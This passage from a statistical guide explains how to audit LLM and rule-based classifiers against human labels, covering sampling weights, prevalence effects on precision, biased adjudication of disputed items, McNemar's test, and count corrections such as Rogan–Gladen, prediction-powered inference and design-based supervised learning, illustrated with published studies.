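They also seem to have swapped precision and recall. Each human category had 79 posts after the first round of discarding, so recall must be a whole number of posts divided by 79. The published precision, 0.722 to three decimals, fits this (57 of 79). The published recall of 0.695 doesn't, since 55 of 79 would be 0.696 and 54 would be 0.684, but it does fit 57 of 82, which would be the precision. The unanimous figures show the same pattern. If the two were swapped, recall rose from 0.72 to 0.81 once the disputed posts were removed, and precision barely changed.

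Even with the names corrected, the figures describe an artificial mix rather than the 142,652 posts. The filter had passed half of the posts sampled, and people had found half of those left in the sample comprehensible. The published numbers allow a better estimate because the researchers discarded only comprehensible posts in the first round, so all 79 incomprehensible ones remained. The filter had passed 22 or 25 of these, depending on which category the researchers treated as positive. People therefore found 75 to 78 of the 100 passed posts comprehensible, and 43 to 46 of the 100 removed ones.

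Each passed post in the sample stands for about 894 posts and each removed one for about 533. With these weights, the filter kept 73% to 75% of the comprehensible posts and removed 56% to 61% of the incomprehensible ones. It therefore threw out about a quarter of the posts that people could have judged, which matters for the study's conclusions.

These weights differ by less than a factor of two, so balancing by the filter's label distorted the results only moderately. The same study also used GPT-4o to filter posts that were "not safe for work". It flagged only 1,937 of the 89,383 posts, so the weights for this filter differ by a factor of 45. The researchers again drew 100 flagged and 100 unflagged posts, this time without balancing by the human label, and one of the two raters agreed with the filter on 93.0% of them.

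That leaves 14 disagreements. Assuming the rater's labels are right, the filter's estimated recall is 100% if all 14 were false alarms. If all 14 were unsafe posts that the filter missed, they represent about 12,200 posts in the collection, and estimated recall is only 14%. The second case is unlikely for such an easy category, but the overall agreement rate can't rule it out. Separate results for the flagged and unflagged halves would have shown how many of the 14 were misses.

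### Precision in a different collection

Weights require a sample drawn from the collection of interest. Often an auditor has only a ready-made test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, or wants to know how a classifier will do on material that nobody has labelled. If recall and specificity are known, precision at any prevalence is

precision = recall × prevalence / [recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

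For the invented classifier, this gives 94.7% when half of the posts are threats, 48.6% when 5% are, 15.4% when 1% are and 1.8% when 0.1% are.

The formula needs the true recall and specificity, so it works on a sample balanced by the human label but not on one balanced by the classifier's label. In the sample balanced only by the classifier's label, the precision was already right, but an auditor who entered the distorted recall of 98.9% and specificity of 65.9% would replace it with 13% at a prevalence of 5%.

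In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) used real data to measure the effect of prevalence. Their detector was a simple rule, not an LLM. It searched the prices of S&P 500 futures, contracts tied to the main US share index, for sudden moves that might mark an economic announcement. They ran it on three sets of dates and compared the results with official records.

| Dates searched | Share with a real announcement | Precision |
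|---|---|---|
| The Federal Reserve's meeting calendar | 100% | 100% |
| First Friday of each month, for jobs figures | 82% | 91.0% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month, for inflation figures | 10.5% | 18.3% |

The detector's measured average precision on the third set was 18.3%, very close to the 17.7% the formula predicted. Someone who had tested the detector on the first two sets would have expected 95.5%.

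To make this prediction, Huang and colleagues used the detector's recall on the third set, which an auditor wouldn't normally know in advance. Recall was 90% on the Federal Reserve's calendar and about two-thirds on the other two sets. With a recall of 90%, the formula would have predicted about 23%, which is still a far better prediction than 95.5%.

The detector's perfect precision on the Federal Reserve's calendar is almost useless as evidence. Every date on it had a real announcement, so false alarms were impossible, and even a detector that accepted every date would have scored 100%. The smaller the share of negatives in a test set, the less it can show about false alarms, which determine precision when positives are rare.

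Brabec, Komárek and colleagues show that a change in prevalence can reverse which of two classifiers has the higher F1. Suppose a stricter competitor to the invented classifier has a recall of 70% and a specificity of 99%. On a sample with equal numbers of threats and harmless posts, the original has the higher F1, 0.92 to 0.82. On the full collection, where only 5% of posts are threats, the competitor has the higher F1, 0.74 to 0.63. If F1 is the right measure, anyone who chose between them on a balanced sample would pick the wrong one for this collection.

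The formula also assumes that recall and specificity stay the same in the new collection, which may not be true if the language is different. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, built detectors for eight worrying behaviours in chatbot replies, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting the chatbot as a substitute for human company. Their simplest detector had an average precision of 76.3% on held-out replies that a person had labelled. They then ran it on real conversations with Replika, a commercial AI companion, and a person checked 100 flagged cases without seeing which detector had flagged them. After the researchers weighted the results, precision was 38.1%, although this estimate was uncertain and covered six of the eight behaviours.

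Part of this drop may be due to prevalence, since the researchers had enriched the first set with positives. But the Replika conversations contained a lot of role play, which the detector's training data left out. Without recall and specificity on the Replika conversations, there is no way to separate the two causes. An auditor who can label some of the new material should therefore do so, and use the formula only as a first guess.

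Akpinar and colleagues used LLMs to label 47,062 replies for each behaviour, and only 2.7% of the labels were positive. A person checked 2,959 labels in a balanced sample, enriched with positives, and agreed with 92.4% of them. The researchers note that this isn't an estimate of accuracy across all the labels. That accuracy would depend almost entirely on the negative labels, which made up 97.3% of the total but a much smaller share of the sample.

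### Agreement in enriched samples

Enrichment affects kappa too, even if raw agreement hardly changes. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write, with AI assistance, about how events such as a satellite cyberattack would affect their own lives. To identify participants who already had settled views on the subject, they used GPT-4.1-mini to check the participants' written feedback for signs of such views. It flagged only 10.3% of responses.

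Two people then checked 200 responses independently and without seeing the model's labels. The researchers drew 100 of these at random. They chose the other 100 using labels from an earlier draft of the prompt, taking 55 responses labeled as showing settled views and 45 that weren't. They reported agreement for the full sample and for the random half.

| Comparison | Kappa, all 200 | Kappa, random 100 | Raw agreement, all 200 | Raw agreement, random 100 |
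|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and rater A | 0.91 | 0.71 | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Model and rater B | 0.80 | 0.66 | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Rater A and rater B | 0.83 | 0.80 | 92.5% | 96.0% |

The model and rater A disagreed on about one response in 20 or fewer in both the full sample and its random part, but their kappa was 0.20 lower in the random part. Most of the difference comes from chance agreement, which was 57% in the full sample, where each marked nearly a third of responses as positive, and 83% in the random part, where each marked about a tenth.

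The random part is the better guide to agreement across all the responses, because it has the same mix. But it contains only about ten positives, so its kappa is very uncertain. The full sample has enough positives to show whether the model recognises a settled view, but the researchers chose many of them because an earlier version of the same prompt had flagged them. As Ashkinaze and colleagues point out, this can inflate the model's agreement with people. Positives that both versions of the prompt missed could enter the sample only through the random draws. Rater A also wrote the model's prompt from the codebook, which may help explain why the model agreed better with A than with B.

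Choosing the sample with a different model's labels reduces this problem only as far as the two models make different mistakes. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) used two LLMs to rate how strongly chatbot replies endorsed a distressed person's view of events. They chose replies for human checking partly by the scores of one LLM, Qwen 3.8 Max, to cover both strong and weak endorsement. Two clinically trained raters, who couldn't see the LLMs' ratings, then judged 60 replies. Agreement with their average rating was 0.63 for Qwen and 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 5, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones.

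Claude had no part in choosing the replies, so its similar result is somewhat reassuring. But the two LLMs agreed at 0.75, and a reply that both wrongly scored as neutral would have been less likely to be selected. Chi and colleagues say the sample was meant to test agreement across the range of scores, not to estimate how common endorsement is.

Ashkinaze and colleagues could have combined their two half-samples by weighting, which requires knowing how many responses the draft prompt marked as positive and how many as negative. Each of the 200 responses would count according to its chance of selection, so kappa would reflect the real mix of positives and negatives while drawing on about 60 positives instead of ten.

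## When rater and model disagree, who is right?

Suppose a rater and the classifier agree on 180 of 200 posts. The auditor treats the rater's labels as correct, so the other 20 posts count as the classifier's mistakes and its accuracy is 90%. Someone then reads those 20 posts and finds that the rater was plainly wrong about some of them. If the auditor corrects those labels without rechecking the 180 posts they agreed on, the classifier will usually look better than it is.

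### What causes disagreements

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread the post | Several people, labelling separately, reject the model's label and cite the same rule | Count it as an error and look for similar ones |
| The rater slipped | The same rater changes their answer when the post comes up again | Correct the label and look for the same slip in other posts |
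| The codebook has a gap | Raters stick to their answers but read a rule differently, often on posts of one kind | Settle the rule, then relabel every post it affects |
| One side lacked context | The answer changes when the rater sees the whole thread or the full text | Check what each side received and fix the difference |
| The post is ambiguous | Informed people still disagree, with full context and a clear rule | Keep the split and report it separately |

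It makes sense to check first what text the rater and the model were each given, because missing context can look like any of the other causes of disagreement. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, studied AI models that operate software tools by writing commands. They used a simple text-matching rule to find outputs that contained a command, and had a person check 98 of its classifications. In 12 cases the rule found a command and the rater didn't. In 11 of these, the rater had read a block of program code, taken it for a direct answer and stopped before reaching the command. More careful reading would have helped in those cases but not in the twelfth, where the rater's copy of the output ended at character 2,400 and the command began at character 2,585.

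How an auditor should handle missing context depends on the purpose of the audit. To find out whether a classifier applies the definition as people do, the auditor should give the raters and the classifier the same text. If the auditor wants to know how many threats exist, the raters should see the whole thread, even if the classifier can't. A threat recognisable only from the thread then counts as a miss, although a better prompt wouldn't have caught it.

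*Automated Scoring of Chromogenic Media for Detection of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus* shows how disagreements can be sorted by cause. Software and laboratory technologists looked for bacterial colonies in images of culture plates, and supervisors reviewed the images on which they disagreed. The supervisors attributed each disagreement to leftover specimen material that had coloured the plate, a borderline colony colour, or a colony that the technologist had missed. These causes correspond roughly to a model error, an ambiguous item and a rater slip. A laboratory can use such a list to decide what to fix. But the supervisors saw only disputed images, so they could not find colonies that both the technologist and the software had missed.

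### Why rechecking only the disputed posts misleads

Suppose an expert reviews the 20 disputed posts and sides with the classifier on 12 of them. If the auditor corrects those 12 labels, the classifier's measured accuracy rises from 90% to 96% (192 of 200). But nobody has rechecked the other 180. If the rater and the classifier made the same mistake on nine of them, the classifier is right about only 171 + 12 = 183 posts, or 91.5%.

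This procedure can raise the score but never lower it, because the expert reviews only the disputed posts. Even an expert who tossed a coin for each disputed post would side with the classifier on about ten of them and raise its accuracy to 95%.

Medical researchers call the procedure discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. It has long been common in studies that compare a new test with an imperfect older one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, advises against it in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007).

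The guidance gives an example with 220 patients, in which the two tests agree on 211, or 95.9%. A definitive test settles the other nine patients, eight of them in favour of the new test, so agreement appears to rise to 99.5%. But both tests are wrong about seven of the 211 patients on whom they agree, so the new test is right about only 212 of the 220, or 96.4%. Sensitivity is overstated by more, because six of those seven are patients with the condition whom both tests missed. The new test seems to detect 97.8% of patients with the condition but actually detects 86.3%.

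Researchers still use the method. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* describes further tests on 62 disputed results, 34 of which remained unresolved, and reports that agreement on positive results then "improved to 95.3%". *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also reports an investigation of disputed results, but leaves the performance figures unchanged. An auditor who can recheck only the disputed posts should likewise publish the findings without changing the original figures.

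### How to adjudicate fairly

A better method is to have an adjudicator judge both the disputed posts and a random sample of those the rater and model agreed on. The FDA describes the same design for medical tests, and stresses that the method used to settle disputes must be a trustworthy standard.

For the 200 posts, the auditor might send the adjudicator all 20 disputed posts and a random 60 of the 180 agreed ones. Each of the 60 then represents three agreed posts. If the adjudicator finds that the rater and the classifier were both wrong about three of the 60, the auditor can estimate nine shared mistakes among the 180. The classifier's estimated accuracy is (180 − 9 + 12) / 200, or 91.5%. Finding one more or one fewer shared mistake would change the estimate by 1.5 points. The estimate is imprecise, but far better than the 96% that comes from assuming there are no shared mistakes.

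If positives are rare, the auditor should sample agreed positives and agreed negatives separately. With accurate raters, a random sample of 200 posts from the invented collection would include about nine that the rater and the model both called threats and about 180 that both called harmless. The adjudicator can recheck all nine and a random share of the 180. Each group then needs its own weight, because the two are sampled at different rates.

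The agreed posts also help to keep the adjudicator blind. If a batch contains only disputed posts, an adjudicator who sees the rater's yes-or-no label can infer the classifier's. Even with both labels hidden, an adjudicator who knows that every post is disputed may look for reasons to overrule the rater. The auditor should therefore hide both labels and shuffle the agreed and disputed posts together. Once the adjudicator has recorded a decision, the auditor can reveal the labels and ask what went wrong, since answering that usually requires seeing both.

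An adjudicator should also have some advantage over the original raters, such as more expertise, more time or access to the full conversation. If an adjudicator without such an advantage breaks ties between one rater and the classifier, the reference label is in effect a majority vote that includes the classifier's label. The FDA warns against any reference that uses the results of the test under evaluation, because such a reference tends to favour that test.

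For similar reasons, an adjudicator shouldn't work in the same way as the classifier. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* discusses studies that used PCR, a technique for detecting genetic material, to settle disagreements between older laboratory methods and a new test that was also based on PCR. The researchers expected the extra PCR tests to agree with the new test. They generally did when only the new test was positive, but when only the older methods were positive, the extra tests agreed more often with the older methods. These results aren't clear evidence of bias, but the researchers were right not to treat the extra tests as independent. An auditor who uses a second LLM to settle disagreements has the same problem.

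If some posts defeat the adjudicator too, the auditor can report the best and worst cases, as with other posts that nobody can label.

### Three audits and what their reviewers checked

Wang and Sang's study shows how much the choice of items to re-examine matters. Their rater and their text-matching rule initially agreed on 86.7% of the 98 outputs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. They then re-examined only the 13 disputed outputs and changed ten labels, all to match the rule, which raised agreement to 96.9% and kappa to 0.94.

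They recognised that this method could only improve the result, so they had a second rater label the same outputs, this time without cutting any off at character 2,400. A third person, who saw nobody's labels, then judged the 15 outputs on which the two raters and the rule did not all agree. These included at least two on which the first rater and the rule had agreed. The third person decided against the rule on six of the 15, so the rule's final agreement with the reference labels was 93.9% and its kappa was 0.87.

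This procedure was much fairer, although nobody rechecked the 83 unanimous outputs. The researchers had also stored only the first 4,000 characters of each output, and ten of the 98 reached that limit. The rule, both raters and the adjudicator would all have missed any command after that point.

In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, two reviewers blindly relabelled 200 benchmark documents and gave the same label to 197. The model disagreed with the benchmark on 25 documents, and the reviewers judged the benchmark's label wrong for 15 of these and the model's label wrong for 10.

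Crediting the model with those 15 would raise its accuracy from 87.5% to 95%. The published figure after adjudication, which excludes the five ambiguous documents, is 90.8%. That means 18 errors in 195 documents, not ten, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The reviewers had relabelled all 200 documents, so they may also have found mistakes where the model and the benchmark agreed. But their second review covered only 18 disputed cases in which the benchmark's label looked doubtful, so on its own it would have been as one-sided as Wang and Sang's first attempt.

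In *The record is part of the task*, Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) examined a small neural network that used technicians' reports on faulty cockpit displays to predict which parts the workshop had replaced. The reference labels came from the company's record of parts used. The network's predictions did not match these labels for 168 of 1,279 repairs, and maintenance engineers reviewed all 168 with an academic colleague.

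| Verdict | Repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The report and the parts record conflict | 126 | The report describes a faulty processor card and a damaged key panel. The network predicts both, but the record lists only the panel. |
| The network made a mistake | 35 | The report describes failed tests of the key panel, which the workshop replaced. The network predicts no replacement. |
| No category fits | 7 | The display needs a new power-supply card, which isn't among the categories. |

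Counting the 126 conflicts as correct would raise the network's accuracy from 86.9% to 96.7%, but Ihshaish and colleagues don't claim the higher figure. The reviewers saw the report, the label and the prediction side by side, so the prediction may have swayed them. They also reviewed none of the 1,111 repairs that the network had classified correctly, some of which may have had equally unreliable records. The researchers call for a blinded audit that includes correctly classified repairs.

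Even if the reviewers were right about all 126, the network's answers would be correct only for some purposes. A company can count them as correct if it wants to summarise what its technicians wrote. But to forecast demand for spare parts, it needs to know which parts the workshop actually used, and a faithful reading of a misleading report will give it the wrong forecast.

### Which way the disagreements run

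An auditor can see whether the classifier flags more or fewer posts than the raters before anyone has settled who is right. When counting posts, this matters more than the overall amount of disagreement. The FDA gives the example of two new tests that each agree with an older test on 552 of 572 patients, or 96.5%. Test A gives 41 positives where the older test gives 59, which lowers the count by 31%. Test B gives 59 where the older test gives 41, which raises the count by 44%.

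The same thing can happen in the invented collection of 100,000 posts, which contains 5,000 threats. The three classifiers below each make 5,250 mistakes, so each has an accuracy of 94.75%.

| Classifier | False alarms | Misses | Posts flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented classifier | 4,750 | 500 | 9,250 | 90% | 48.6% |
| One with equal errors | 2,625 | 2,625 | 5,000 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
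| One that mostly misses | 500 | 4,750 | 750 | 5% | 33.3% |

The classifier with as many false alarms as misses gives the right total because the two cancel out. It would still be a poor tool for finding threats, since it misses more than half of them and most of its flags are wrong.

Errors that cancel out in a total may not cancel out within its parts. If most of the false alarms are in English posts and most of the misses are in Spanish ones, the total can be right while a comparison of the two languages is badly wrong. If the classifier raises too many false alarms one year and misses too many posts the next, a researcher will see a decline that never happened. The auditor should check the direction of disagreement in each group or period that the study compares.

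An unweighted balanced sample can even make the less common type of error look more common. The earlier sample of 100 threats and 100 harmless posts contained ten misses and five false alarms, while the full collection has more than nine false alarms for every miss.

### McNemar's test

An imbalance between the two kinds of disagreement could be due to chance, especially in a small sample. McNemar's test uses only the disputed items and calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if both kinds of disagreement were equally likely.

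Suppose that, of the 20 disputed posts in a random sample of 200, the classifier alone flagged 15 and the rater alone flagged five. If each kind were equally likely, the split would behave like 20 tosses of a coin. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of 20 tosses, and 21,700 of them contain five heads or fewer. Counting equally uneven splits in the other direction as well,

*p* = 2 × 21,700 / 1,048,576 = 0.041.

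By the usual threshold of 0.05, this is evidence that the classifier tends to flag more posts than the rater does. A split of 12 to 8 would give a *p* of 0.50 and could easily be due to chance.

The test can't show who is right. If the classifier flagged 15 posts that the rater didn't, it may have raised false alarms, or the rater may have missed threats. The *p*-value also doesn't show how large the difference is, because the calculation ignores the posts on which they agreed. If the rater flagged 5 posts that the classifier didn't, the *p*-value is 0.041 whether the sample has 200 posts or 20,000, but the classifier flags an extra 5% of posts in the smaller sample and only an extra 0.05% in the larger one.

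A high *p*-value doesn't show that two sets of results are interchangeable, either. In another part of their study, Wang and Sang tested two versions of an AI model on 542 programming tasks. Each version solved 248, including 16 that the other failed, so *p* was 1. Wang and Sang rightly call this "not an equivalence result". The versions had different outcomes on 32 tasks, and the data were consistent with a true difference of up to about 3.5 percentage points in either direction.

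The test can hardly detect anything when there are very few disagreements. Even a 5–0 split gives a *p* of 0.0625, so an auditor needs at least six disputed items before *p* can fall below 0.05. The simple version also weights all items equally, so an auditor shouldn't apply it to the raw counts from a balanced sample to learn about the full collection.

### When the model seems to beat the raters

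McNemar's test can also compare how often the rater and the classifier were right. In the first example, the adjudicator sided with the classifier on 12 posts and with the rater on eight. A 12–8 split has a *p* of 0.50, so it is very weak evidence that the classifier is better than the rater.

With yes-or-no labels, either the rater or the classifier must be right about each disputed post, so the classifier was right about exactly four more posts than the rater was, however many mistakes they share. If they share nine, the classifier is right about 183 posts and the rater about 179. If they share 50, the classifier is right about 142 and the rater about 138. The disputed posts alone therefore show which did better on this sample, but not how accurate either is.

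If the adjudicator sided with the classifier on 18 of the 20 posts, *p* would be 0.0004, and the auditor would have good reason to think that the rater was less accurate. The rater's labels would then be a poor standard for judging the classifier. The FDA points out that a new test can disagree with a reference because either one is poor, and that statistics can't show which. The auditor needs better labels for the posts on which the rater and classifier agreed as well as the disputed ones, either for all of them or for a random share.

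It is also worth finding out why the rater did badly before concluding that people can't do the task. In the study by Wang and Sang, the two raters disagreed on 12 outputs, and 11 were longer than 2,400 characters, so the first rater had seen a shortened version. When both had read identical text, they agreed on 61 of 62 outputs. Those 62 were probably easier because they were shorter, but the result suggests that people could do the task well with the full text.

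Whether a model can be right when most people disagree with it depends on how the category is defined. If a platform defines a threat by a legal test, a lawyer may decide that the model applied the test correctly and the raters didn't. But if a researcher wants to count posts that ordinary users would find threatening, their reactions are the standard, and a model that disagrees with most of those users, given the same context, is wrong by definition. An expert adjudicator could make such an audit worse by replacing the users' view with a specialist's.

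### Can the definition change afterwards?

Disagreements often reveal a gap in the codebook. Suppose that six of the 20 disputed posts wish someone dead without threatening to do anything. The classifier flagged them but the rater didn't, and the codebook doesn't mention such posts. If the auditor decides that they count as threats, the classifier's accuracy rises from 90% to 93%; otherwise it stays at 90%. Either rule may be reasonable, but an auditor who knows which one helps the classifier is no longer neutral.

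For medical tests, the FDA recommends creating any new reference standard independently of the new test's results, and ideally before anyone collects a specimen. Content auditors can rarely anticipate every kind of post, but they can look for gaps in the codebook before they see the classifier's labels. In a pilot round, two or more people label the same posts and discuss where they differ. They can then revise the codebook freely, because they don't know which rule would help the classifier.

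If a gap in the definition emerges only after the comparison, fixing it is still better than keeping a definition that nobody can apply consistently. The person who chooses the new rule should see the posts without either side's labels and pick the rule that best fits the study's purpose. Raters then need to relabel every post that the rule might affect, including those on which rater and model agreed. For example, if the new rule counts death wishes as threats, some posts that both sides called harmless might become misses for the model.

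The classifier should also get the new definition. The original 200 posts helped to shape that definition, so the final score should come from new posts. If the auditor can't label more posts, they should publish the results under both definitions and the number of labels that changed. Wang and Sang set a good example by reporting all three estimates of their rule's precision: 95% after the one-sided review, 97.5% against the second rater's labels alone, and 90% after the blind adjudication.

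## How can an audit correct a count made by the classifier?

The classifier in the invented collection labels 94.75% of posts correctly, but it flags 9.25% of all posts as threats when only 5% are, because its false alarms far outnumber its misses. Running it on more posts wouldn't correct the count, because it would make the same mix of errors on them.

An auditor can use the audit's human labels to estimate the error in the classifier's count and adjust the count accordingly. Several methods can be used, and they differ in the kind of sample they require.

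### Working backwards from recall and specificity

Flagged posts are either threats that the classifier caught or harmless posts that it flagged by mistake. So

share flagged = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

The auditor knows the share flagged and can estimate recall and specificity from the audit, which leaves prevalence as the only unknown:

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

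For the invented collection, the formula gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 5%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The formula requires the classifier's recall and specificity on the whole collection. The table shows what happens if the auditor measures them on other mixtures of posts.

| Where the rates come from | Recall | Specificity | Corrected share of threats |
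|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 90% | 95% | 5.0% |
| Clear posts only, as in the earlier example | 97.5% | 96.94% | 6.6% |
| Clear posts only, with fewer false alarms | 95% | 98% | 7.8% |
| 100 flagged and 100 unflagged posts, without weights | 98.9% | 65.9% | −38% |

If the auditor leaves out borderline posts, the classifier appears to raise fewer false alarms than it does, and the formula subtracts too few of them from the count. A specificity of 98% implies that the classifier flags 2% of harmless posts, when it actually flags 5%, so the corrected count is more than 50% too high.

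Statisticians call the denominator, recall + specificity − 1, Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags threats and harmless posts equally often. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies any error in the measured rates. *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, from the job site Indeed, describes an LLM that judged about 4,000 records to estimate the share of poor job recommendations the company could fix with information it already had. The LLM's estimate was 56.4%. People reviewed about 100 of the records, which gave a recall of 73.5% and a specificity of 77.8%, so *J* was 0.51. The corrected share was 66.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 47.9% to 85.3%.

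If those 100 records were a random sample, Indeed could have got a narrower interval by using the human labels alone. When the true share is two-thirds, 100 random human labels give a margin of error of about 9 points, half the margin of the corrected estimate.

For rare categories, the corrected share depends mostly on specificity, and a few mistakes in the human-labeled sample can change it substantially. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, which GPT-5.4 had sorted into similar and not similar. The error rates came from 164 pairs with human labels, and GPT-5.4 wrongly called three of the 94 dissimilar pairs similar. If it had called 5% of a large group of pairs similar, the corrected share would be 2.2%. With one mistake instead of three, the corrected share would be 4.6%, and with five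 it would be below zero.

The estimate turns negative whenever the share flagged is lower than the false-alarm rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. Researchers often report zero instead, but low estimates then no longer offset high ones. In simulations for *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), a study of how to estimate the share of people with coronavirus antibodies, reporting zero made results too high on average when prevalence was at most 5% and specificity at most 95%. The invented collection is right at that limit.

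If the classifier flags nothing, the formula can't correct the count. This happened in one batch in *Catching One in Five* (2026), where an LLM with a recall of about 0.2 checked the work of AI agents that handle transactions. A count of zero from such a classifier could mean that there were no problems, or that there were many of a kind it doesn't detect.

### Adding back the average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need recall or specificity. It has three steps:

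1. Calculate the share of the whole collection that the classifier flags.
2. Have people label a random sample, and subtract the classifier's share of positives in that sample from the human share.
3. Add this difference to the share from the first step.

Suppose raters find ten threats in a random sample of 200 posts, and the classifier flags 19 of the same 200. The human share is 5% and the classifier's is 9.5%, so the classifier's share is 4.5 points too high in the sample. Subtracting 4.5 points from the classifier's share of all posts, 9.25%, gives a corrected estimate of 4.75%.

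The estimate is unbiased, meaning that the average result of many such audits would be exactly right, however bad the classifier is. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, also prove that in large samples PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. But it isn't always more precise than the human labels alone. To see why, we can write the same calculation another way:

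estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (classifier's share in the collection − classifier's share in the sample).

Plain PPI sets λ to 1. The 200 posts include slightly more flagged posts (9.5%) than the collection does (9.25%), so they probably include slightly too many threats as well. Plain PPI subtracts the full difference of 0.25 percentage points from the human share, which is too much because only about half of flagged posts are threats. When the collection is much larger than the sample, the best λ is the share of threats among flagged posts minus the share among unflagged ones. Here the best λ is 0.48, which gives an estimate of 4.88%.

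*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a good choice of λ makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. The next table gives approximate 95% margins of error for the invented collection. Every method uses 200 accurate human labels.

| Method | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone, random sample | ±3.0 |
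| Rogan–Gladen, random sample | ±3.6 |
| Plain PPI, random sample | ±3.1 |
| PPI with the best λ, random sample | ±2.3 |
| 100 flagged and 100 unflagged posts, weighted | ±1.6 |

With this classifier, the Rogan–Gladen correction and plain PPI both give slightly worse estimates than the human labels alone. PPI with the best λ is about as precise as 340 random human labels would be without the classifier. The Rogan–Gladen correction is still useful when the audited items aren't a random sample of the collection, for example when the auditor has only a test set with equal numbers of threats and harmless posts. But it then assumes that the classifier has the same error rates on the audited items as on the collection.

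### When some items are more likely to be audited

The last row of the table has the smallest margin because half of the labels go to flagged posts, where most of the threats are. Basic PPI gives every item the same chance of selection. Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, allows unequal chances, as long as the auditor knows them and none is zero.

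DSL gives every item in the collection an adjusted label. An item that nobody audited gets a prediction of its human label. For an audited item,

adjusted label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection.

Suppose the prediction is the classifier's label, 1 for a threat and 0 for a harmless post, and the auditor draws 100 flagged and 100 unflagged posts. Each flagged post then has a 1 in 92.5 chance of selection, and each unflagged post has a 1 in 907.5 chance.

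- If a rater agrees with the classifier, the label stays at 1 or 0.
- If a rater calls a flagged post harmless, its label becomes 1 − 92.5, or −91.5.
- If a rater calls an unflagged post a threat, its label becomes 907.5.

These labels make no sense for individual posts, but they give the right total on average, because each false alarm found in the sample also corrects for about 92 that nobody checked. If raters find 51 false alarms and one missed threat, the corrected total is 9,250 − 51 × 92.5 + 907.5, or 5,440 threats. That is 5.4% of the collection, the same result as with sampling weights.

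The full method improves the prediction by training a second statistical model on the audited items. This model predicts the human label from the LLM's label and other facts about the item, such as its author or length. Egami and colleagues split the items into five groups and predict the labels in each group with a model trained on the other four, so that no item's human label affects its own prediction. If the second model is poor, the estimate is less precise, but in large samples it still isn't biased.

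Egami and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning (DSL) with 100 human labels per task and Flan-UL2, an older LLM. On a misinformation task, the LLM labeled 78% of items correctly, but its raw count was off by 9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals from its labels contained the true value less than 1% of the time. The DSL intervals contained it 96% of the time. The typical error was 4.3 points with DSL and 5.0 with the human labels alone. On a toxicity task, where the LLM labeled only 57% of items correctly, DSL was barely better than the human labels alone, with a typical error of 4.9 points compared with 5.0.

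An item's chance of selection can change during the audit. The method in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an item a higher chance if its human label is hard to predict from the labels collected so far. It sets the chance before anyone sees the item's human label, and never below a fixed minimum. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to produce a confidence interval 10 points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. Unlike ordinary confidence intervals, these intervals remain valid if the auditor checks the results repeatedly and stops once they are precise enough.

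### Why comparisons can go wrong when the total is right

Researchers often want to compare groups, such as parties, languages or years. Suppose half of the invented posts are addressed to politicians from party A and half to those from party B. Both parties receive the same number of threats, but the posts to party B contain more violent figures of speech, which the classifier mistakes for threats.

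| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| True share of threats | 5% | 5% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 97% | 93% |
| Share flagged | 7.35% | 11.15% |
| Corrected with the overall rates (90% and 95%) | 2.8% | 7.2% |
| Corrected with each party's own rates | 5% | 5% |

The classifier's overall accuracy is still 94.75%, but party B seems to receive 52% more threats than party A. With this many posts, the false difference is more than 20 times its standard error, so it would be statistically significant on any test.

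Correcting both parties with the overall recall and specificity makes the total right but the comparison worse. The gap between the parties grows from 3.8 points to 4.5, because the formula divides it by *J*. Fiedler (2026) describes this problem in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, in which LLMs graded the answers of two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to difficult exam questions. One grader's *J* in biology was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. For one comparison in biology, a correction that used the same error rates for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each group, and distrusting a shared correction if the values clearly differ. A small measured difference doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe, because a small audit can easily miss a real difference.

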